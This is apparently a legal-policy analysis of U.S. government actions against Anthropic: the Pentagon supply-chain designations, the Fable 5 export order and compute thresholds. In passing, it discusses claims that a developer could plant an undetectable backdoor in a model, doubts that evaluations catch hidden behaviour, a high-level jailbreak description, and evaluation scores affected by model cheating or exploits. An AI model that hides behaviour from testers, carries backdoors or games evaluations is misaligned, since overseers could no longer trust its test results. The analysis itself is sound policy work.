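| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reviewing court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

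Congress enacted the first statute in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks, as Lawfare explains. The second, from 2018, lets an excluded company challenge its exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

### What Judge Lin found missing

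In the California case, the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also thought Claude might "drift" as Anthropic added data, or contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the administrative record to explain how Anthropic could interfere with a model that the military was already using. Anthropic said in sworn statements that it could not, and the government did not rebut them. Once the company has delivered a model, it can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It can't send an update either, because a new version is a separate model that the Pentagon must test and approve first.

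The government stopped relying on the claim of access and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining ground was its distrust of the company, for which it cited three incidents.

- Michael said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call it in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits.
- An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.
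- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that Claude refused some of its prompts. It was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Lin saw no reason in any of this to expect sabotage, and officials had not acted as if they expected it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

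Judge Lin held that the designation did not fit the statute, which is aimed at covert attacks by adversaries. Anthropic had argued openly for its contract terms, and asking questions or being stubborn does not make a supplier an adversary. The government asked for maximum deference, arguing that predicting supply-chain risk was within its expertise. Judge Lin answered that even with such deference, a court could not uphold a finding that had no articulable basis.

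The Pentagon had also broken the statute's procedural rules. Hegseth had to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none were available but did not discuss any, although the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement. A regulation also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it. Judge Lin would not excuse these errors as harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

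### The argument that nobody can check the model

After dropping the claim of access, the government argued instead that Anthropic could "poison" a future version of Claude before delivery, and that the flaw would be hard to detect because AI models are opaque.

Judge Lin gave three answers. First, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies already tested each new version before using it, including with prompts that imitated real tasks, and the government offered no evidence that those tests would miss a planted flaw. Second, the Pentagon decided when to install a new version, so a worry about future models did not require action in March. Third, many defence suppliers could try to hide something in an update, so opacity did not set Anthropic apart.

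Her first answer relies on the lack of contrary evidence. She did not find that the tests could detect a model trained to hide something, and METR's doubts about pre-release evaluations suggest the tests might not. An agency that included research on hidden behaviour in its record could make a stronger case than the Pentagon did.

Her last answer would be a bigger problem for a licensing agency. If every frontier model is opaque, opacity might justify strict conditions for all of them, but it can't explain why the agency refused one developer and licensed another. The agency would need evidence about that particular model or developer, and in Judge Lin's view distrust of a critic was not enough.

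### A reason written after the decision

Judge Lin also thought the stated reason was probably a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, but Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and the formal determination came on Tuesday. Nobody in the Pentagon appears to have recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the public dispute. The Pentagon's explanation then changed in court. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but his declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates.

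The e-cigarette makers could not overcome the presumption that officials act properly. Judge Lin, however, thought the Pentagon's record showed signs of bad faith, so she admitted Michael's email of 4 March even though it was not in the record. This is an important exception for developers, since courts usually consider only the agency's own file.

Pretext also supported Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Judge Lin held that it had not shown this. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the designation.

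The judge vacated the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic and admitted that the ban had no basis in statute.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the argument in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic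 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Since *Loper Bright*, the Pentagon's reading of the word has had no special authority. Anthropic argued that the nearby statutory words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited it to hostile acts. The National Law Review reports that the majority disagreed because people also use "manipulate" without implying bad intent. The majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", in a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, which counted as manipulation under this definition, whatever the company's motive.

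The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk of this kind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It seems to have relied mainly on Claude's training. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought this training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. Anthropic's lack of access, which had defeated the government's case in California, therefore made little difference in Washington.

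The second statute also required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic said the Pentagon could have ended its contracts without labeling the company a national security threat. The majority answered that ending them for the same stated reasons would have damaged the company's reputation just as much. It also noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. In the majority's view, Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude.

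That is a sensible reason, but Judge Lin had found no discussion of alternatives in the record before her. Under *Chenery*, Hegseth would have had to give the reason himself when he made the decision.

The Pentagon had also skipped the notice that the second statute normally requires. The majority called this harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" the decision, according to Anthropic's later petition as quoted by The Vanguard USA. National Law Review reports that the majority also thought a chance to respond afterwards satisfied the Constitution, given the need to act quickly. But the Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude, so it is hard to see why it could not have waited a week or two for a reply.

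Five weeks earlier, the same court had taken a stricter view in *Hesai*, a case about a firm that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond would have made no difference, as Judge Lin notes in her order.

Judge Henderson dissented. At the argument she had said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her opinion she read "or otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, like the other items in the list. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced a contract term the government disliked, even a lawful term applied in good faith. Under that reading, according to the National Law Review, a company might count as a supply-chain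 risk solely because it can push updates to its software.

### What explains the different results

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive on Anthropic's part, and it relied on the differences between her statute and its own instead of rejecting her reasoning. Both courts could be reading their definitions correctly. But the D.C. Circuit's definition could be read another way, since Judge Henderson thought it also required hostility.

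The evidence explains less of the difference between the two courts' decisions. Mondaq describes the cases as resting on the same facts and record. Judge Lin did review more government actions, because Anthropic had also challenged the announcements by Trump and Hegseth in her court. Those announcements contained the clearest attacks on the company's views. The petition in Washington concerned only the formal determination under the second statute.

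Deference on national security does not fully explain the judges' votes either. Judge Henderson joined the April order that let the exclusion continue during a war, yet she voted to strike down the exclusion in September. Deference probably mattered most on whether less intrusive measures were available, where the two statutes required much the same finding. Judge Lin treated Hegseth's statement as boilerplate, but the majority let him decide how much disruption a gradual withdrawal would cause.

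The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's public advocacy, because the Pentagon had done business with the company through years of such advocacy and had acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Lin reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated the two limits throughout those years, and concluded that it acted because Anthropic had begun criticising it in public.

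The timing alone doesn't show why the Pentagon excluded Claude, because both the Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" and the open quarrel were new by early 2026. The wording of Michael's memorandum and the two announcements favours Judge Lin's view, at least that the quarrel contributed. It is harder to say whether the Pentagon would have excluded a company that refused the term quietly. Judge Lin decided that point by holding that the government had to prove it would have.

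### Further review

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

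Judge Lin's injunction in California blocks the first designation but not the second, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and its contractors' military work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Risk findings without a test

Neither ruling depended on a validated test of Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority did not need one, because its reading of the statute made Anthropic's conduct the main issue, and nobody disputed that the company trains Claude to follow certain values. Judge Lin raised testing only to point out that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests were inadequate.

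Yet part of the dispute would have been easy to measure. The Pentagon feared that Claude would not do what the military needed. Judge Lin's order describes the two limits as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, while the majority focused on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. Testers could have given the military version a few hundred lawful tasks and counted how many it refused. The refusal count would have shown whether the training interfered with real work, though it could not have ruled out a hidden flaw.

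A licensing agency should be careful about relying on the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The Pentagon was choosing a supplier during a war, and a customer can usually stop buying a product without proving that it is dangerous. An agency that refuses a licence makes the choice for every customer, so a court would probably expect more evidence, particularly if the statute required a finding about what the model can do rather than what its developer has done.

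The agency in the example denial has an advantage over the Pentagon because its concern is specific to the model. The test transcripts would show the model's exploits, so the agency would not have to argue that all AI is opaque or that the developer is untrustworthy. But it would still lose under Judge Lin's approach if it merely asserted that no licence condition could reduce the risk.

The agency's conduct around the decision would also matter. Suppose its director complained online about the developer's "arrogance" on Friday, and on Monday staff chose the scoring rule that produced 270 hours. The developer could argue that staff picked the rule to reach a result the director had already announced. With three defensible rules available, the agency would struggle to disprove this unless it had recorded its choice before seeing the scores.

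## The Fable 5 export order: restricting a model under a law exempt from ordinary review

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in two courts, the Commerce Department told the company to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. The requirement lasted 18 days. It came closer to AI licensing than the Pentagon's designations did because it governed who could use the models, not just what the military bought. But Commerce acted under an export statute that Congress had exempted from the APA, so a challenger could not have used most of the arguments that decided the earlier cases.

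### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main demand. The company needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving access to any "foreign person", meaning anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

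The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while still testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

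Two more letters brought the models back.

| Letter | What Commerce decided | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Any foreign person's access to either model requires a licence | None, apart from the laws it cited |
| 26 June | Listed organisations may use Mythos 5 without one | "Appropriate safeguards are in place" |
| 30 June | Neither model requires a licence | Three commitments by Anthropic |

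Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

None of the letters included a test that a model could pass or fail. By 26 June, Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who should not have it. Lutnick did not say how large the risk had been or what had reduced it. The commitments of 30 June were to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity.

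Lutnick also kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, so it is not neutral, but the wording it quotes supports the criticism.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

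A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one for Fable 5, and the government learned of their report.

The administration's account came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the export control only after the company refused.

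Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, and several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

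Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence either side made public, although the company was testing its own defence. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation behind the order. Anthropic did not say in either of its statements whether it had refused an earlier request to fix the model. A refusal would explain why officials lost patience, but not why they restricted one model for something other models could also do.

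Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Nobody had set a target rate beforehand.

Anthropic concedes that the industry has not agreed on how to rate a jailbreak, and that governments have not agreed on when to act on one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion.

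### The "is informed" letter

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually controls products by publishing rules, but it can also tell one company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once.

Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concerned particular customers and often came before a public restriction. The Fable 5 letter was unprecedented because it covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

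The June letter cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names six countries: Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use and applied the requirement everywhere. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

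On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the control. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) asks which technical evaluations he relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade him to lift the control. It also asks whether Commerce completed the interagency and public-notice process that, in the members' reading, the statute requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. A court reviewing a licence refusal under *State Farm* would have wanted answers to most of these questions.

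### Does answering a prompt export a model?

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a prompt and receive text, while the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) stay on a server. The Commerce Department's export rules cover sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. It is unsettled whether an answer to a prompt counts as either.

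The Harvard Law Review essay argues that treating use of the model as a release is a considerable stretch. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In 2016 the Bureau wrote that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Weights fit the export rules much better. But Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the problem.

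Commerce could answer that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes recover source code from ordinary finished software, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than cutting off all users, including those with harmless requests such as help with a spreadsheet.

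In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

### What the exemption removes

In a normal APA case, a court would decide for itself what "export" means, but here it might never reach that question. The statute exempts Commerce's export-control work from section 551, sections 553 to 559 and sections 701 to 706 of title 5 (Justia, *§4821. Administrative procedure*, 2024).

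The exempted sections make up most of the APA, including notice and comment, the licensing safeguards in section 558 and the right to have a court set aside an arbitrary decision. Section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, is not among them, so outsiders can still request documents, though the government can withhold classified ones. The exemption has two exceptions, both for penalty proceedings, so a company might have to break an export order to get a formal hearing.

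Congress did not write the exemption with AI in mind. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had almost the same clause, as Justia's *§ 2412. Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows. According to the National Academies, the 1979 act was the only major export-control statute that gave the Commerce Department such an exemption.

The agency's letter in the example denial, which gave little more than a score and a limit, would probably fail under *State Farm*. If Commerce sent the same letter under the export statute, the exemption would prevent the developer from arguing that the agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem, and the letter would probably stand. The example letter also contains more reasoning than Lutnick's letter of 12 June.

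Anthropic would also have been unable to use its best argument, which was unequal treatment. The Cato Institute pointed out that if the government was worried about cyber capabilities, it should have sent letters to other laboratories with similar models. Treating like cases differently without a reason is a standard example of arbitrary action, but that argument is available only where the APA applies.

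*Loper Bright* helps less than usual here because Chief Justice Roberts based the decision on section 706, which the export statute makes inapplicable. Judges might still follow his broader view that interpreting the law is their job, but the government could argue that they don't have to.

### Acting outside the agency's powers

Long before the APA existed, courts could stop officials who exceeded their powers. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), a labour board put professional and non-professional employees in the same bargaining unit without holding the vote the statute required. The Supreme Court let the professionals sue even though the labour statute did not provide for such a suit.

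*NRC v. Texas* (2025), the case about storing spent nuclear fuel, left very little room for such claims. A challenger must show that the agency acted beyond its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute; an ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. The majority compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

The argument about remote use would be hard to win under that test, because it is a claim that Commerce misread the word "export". Without a military-intelligence purpose, the order departs from Commerce's own regulation, not from a statute. The members of Congress may have a better argument in the missing public process, if the statute does make such a process a precondition.

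The Berman Amendment stops the President from using the 1977 emergency law to control "informational materials". A Commerce order that relied on the emergency law would therefore be vulnerable to challenge, but Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act instead.

### Licensing as a prior restraint

The exemption makes the APA inapplicable but does not mention the Constitution. The Supreme Court requires very clear language before it reads a statute as barring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), it let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though he could not challenge his dismissal under the APA.

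Anthropic might have claimed retaliation, as it did in California. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But Hegseth did not sign the letter, and his reaction is weak evidence of Lutnick's motive.

A prior-restraint claim would challenge the licence requirement itself. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship law under which a cinema owner could wait indefinitely for permission. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short fixed time and go to court to stop the film, and that the court must rule promptly. If those conditions applied to AI models, the Fable 5 order would fail because it had no deadline and no standard, and it left the company to start any court case itself.

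Whether they apply depends on whether a model, or its output, is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding, and applicants had no effective review in court. The panel stressed that scientists use source code to exchange ideas and that much other software is not expressive. Its opinion is not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the full court could decide.

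Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than Bernstein's code, because people don't exchange ideas by reading them. A model's answers look more like speech, but in a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The government could also argue that the order's text restricted only foreigners. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A court might still hold the government responsible for that loss of access because it was easy to foresee. Many of the foreigners covered by the order were also living in the United States, where the First Amendment protects them.

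### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on top of Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the US government in the federal trial court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's claim that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

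Anthropic did not join the case. It had strong reasons to negotiate, because it needed Commerce's approval to restore its models and had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* left all these legal questions open.

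If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. That argument can fail when the government itself ends the dispute. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had removed a man from the No Fly List and declared that they would not put him back on it based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his lawsuit was not moot, because the government had failed to show that it would not repeat the conduct.

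Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the control, which would have helped Legion. There is also an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate, and 18 days is surely too short. But to use it, Legion would have had to show a reasonable chance that it would itself lose access again. It would also have been paying lawyers to fight an order that no longer affected it.

### Approval by request

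Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that set up a voluntary programme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release. The order also told officials to write classified benchmarks to decide which models the programme would cover. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the order stated that nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

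The Fable 5 order contradicts the spirit of this promise but probably not its terms. The disclaimer limits what officials may do under one section of the executive order, and Commerce used a different law. Lutnick later said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to the broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary programme but did not publish it.

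A request is even harder to challenge than an export order. It has no legal consequences, so it is probably not a final agency action, and OpenAI agreed to it. A First Amendment challenge might still be possible. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of objectionable ones and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint, and in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) it confirmed that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech. OpenAI would have to prove that it was threatened and persuade a court that releasing a model is speech.

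The left-leaning Center for American Progress and Londoño, writing for a libertarian institute, both conclude that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. Londoño considers it worse than a formal one, because a regulator such as the FDA must at least tie its decisions to specific risks and allow appeals. The description is accurate for Fable 5, because the letter demanded a licence and threatened penalties. Applying it to GPT-5.6 requires an inference. The timing and Altman's complaint suggest that OpenAI felt it had little choice, but a company may also cooperate because it shares the government's concern or wants its goodwill.

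### Speed and secrecy

There is a good case for letting officials act quickly and privately. If a jailbreak turned a widely used model into a hacking tool, attackers could use it within hours. They could learn where to look from a public proposal, and a detailed explanation might reveal the technique. An order is also unusually effective against a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off the same evening. Despite its criticism, the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

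These reasons do not justify everything Commerce did. Officials could have described the problem to Anthropic in a confidential letter, but the company says they gave it only verbal evidence. Secrecy does not require keeping judges out either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* already lets the government show classified evidence to a judge in private, without the other side present, although it does not create a right to judicial review.

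The need to act quickly is a reason to let a court review the order afterwards, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act would work. Even under that Act, the whole Fable 5 episode could have fit within a single 45-day provisional order, before ordinary review became available. Anthropic could at least have demanded a hearing within the department.

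## Training-compute thresholds: whether legal risk favours simple proxies

An agency that kept losing cases over its tests might stop measuring what models can do and switch to a simpler measure, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* describes training compute as the most common way for laws to define a frontier model. Some critics of judicial review would expect this switch, since officials who fear losing in court have a reason to prefer a rigid number to a judgment about danger, even if the number predicts danger poorly. Compute thresholds are a good test of that claim because several are already law.

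### Who chose the numbers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), which brings extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. None of the three laws requires a licence.

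The EU's drafters gave their reasons in the AI Act's preamble (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*), calling training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and noting that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think the drafters probably picked 10^25 as the threshold to capture the most advanced models of the time.

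The American threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and then in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so a model above the threshold would go significantly beyond existing experience.

The EU's drafters did not mention litigation in Recital 111, and the published explanation for 10^26 is also technical. Legislators in California or New York may have worried about lawsuits without saying so, but the history of SB 1047 suggests a different pressure, from critics who said the bill would stifle innovation. An early version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After the criticism, legislators replaced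 this capability test with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

European officials came closest to citing a legal motive in 2025, when the Commission issued guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. The Commission again used a compute figure and said it wanted to provide "legal certainty", as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reported. But the phrase referred to whether companies can tell that the law applies to them, not whether the Commission would win a case. The Commission's AI Office also had a scientific reason, as it considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*.

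Fear of arbitrary-and-capricious review is unlikely to explain these thresholds, because the people who set them were not subject to it. The APA does not apply to Congress, state legislatures or European institutions, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that it does not cover the President either.

In the 1990s, American officials also used a crude number to restrict supercomputer exports, even though export controls were largely sheltered from APA challenges. They defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and officials had to raise it repeatedly. The measure eventually became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

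The claim about legal risk is more plausible for an agency that has to write its own definition. *Legal Considerations* predicts that agencies that can no longer count on *Chevron* deference "may regulate more cautiously in order to avoid being sued". This prediction is untested, since no American agency has yet had to license a model under such a definition.

### Why a number is easier to defend

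Training compute would avoid most of the problems that sank the crash-test dummy. Developers can estimate it in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and rate of use, or they can use a formula that Erben and colleagues recommend:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of the model's parameters (adjustable values) active at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the result. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Even when outsiders must guess some of the inputs, the two methods differ by at most a factor of two. By contrast, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by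 a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR scored cheating.

A compute limit also gives developers notice, because they plan large training runs well in advance and know beforehand whether a model will exceed it. The EU therefore requires them to notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed its limit, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out. The truck makers in *Paccar* had no such certainty. If an agency also counts operations in the same way for everyone, a developer that is refused approval has little basis for claiming that the agency favoured a competitor.

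Judges also accept that any line will look arbitrary to someone who falls just on the wrong side of it. Justice Holmes wrote in a 1928 dissent, in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman*, that when a line is necessary and logic can't fix its exact place, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), when it upheld a law that made immigrants wait five years before they could join part of Medicare.

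Courts give agencies some of the same tolerance. In *Cassell v. FCC* (1998), a dispute over radio licences, the D.C. Circuit said it was generally unwilling to review an agency's line-drawing unless the lines were "patently unreasonable, having no relationship to the underlying regulatory problem".

The D.C. Circuit had enforced the second half of that test in *Leather Industries of America v. EPA* (1994). EPA had limited the chromium and selenium in sewage sludge spread on land. It based the limits on the 99th percentile of a national survey, so nearly all existing sludge already met them. The court sent the limits back because EPA had not connected them to any risk.

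The figure of 10^26 similarly reflected how much computation the largest models of 2023 had used, not how dangerous a model becomes at that size. This matters little if the threshold only decides which models an agency examines. If the agency in the example denial had refused every model above 10^26, two laboratories would have agreed on the measurement, but the developer would still have asked how the number related to "unreasonable risk". Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, so the agency would have to justify one more step than with the time horizon.

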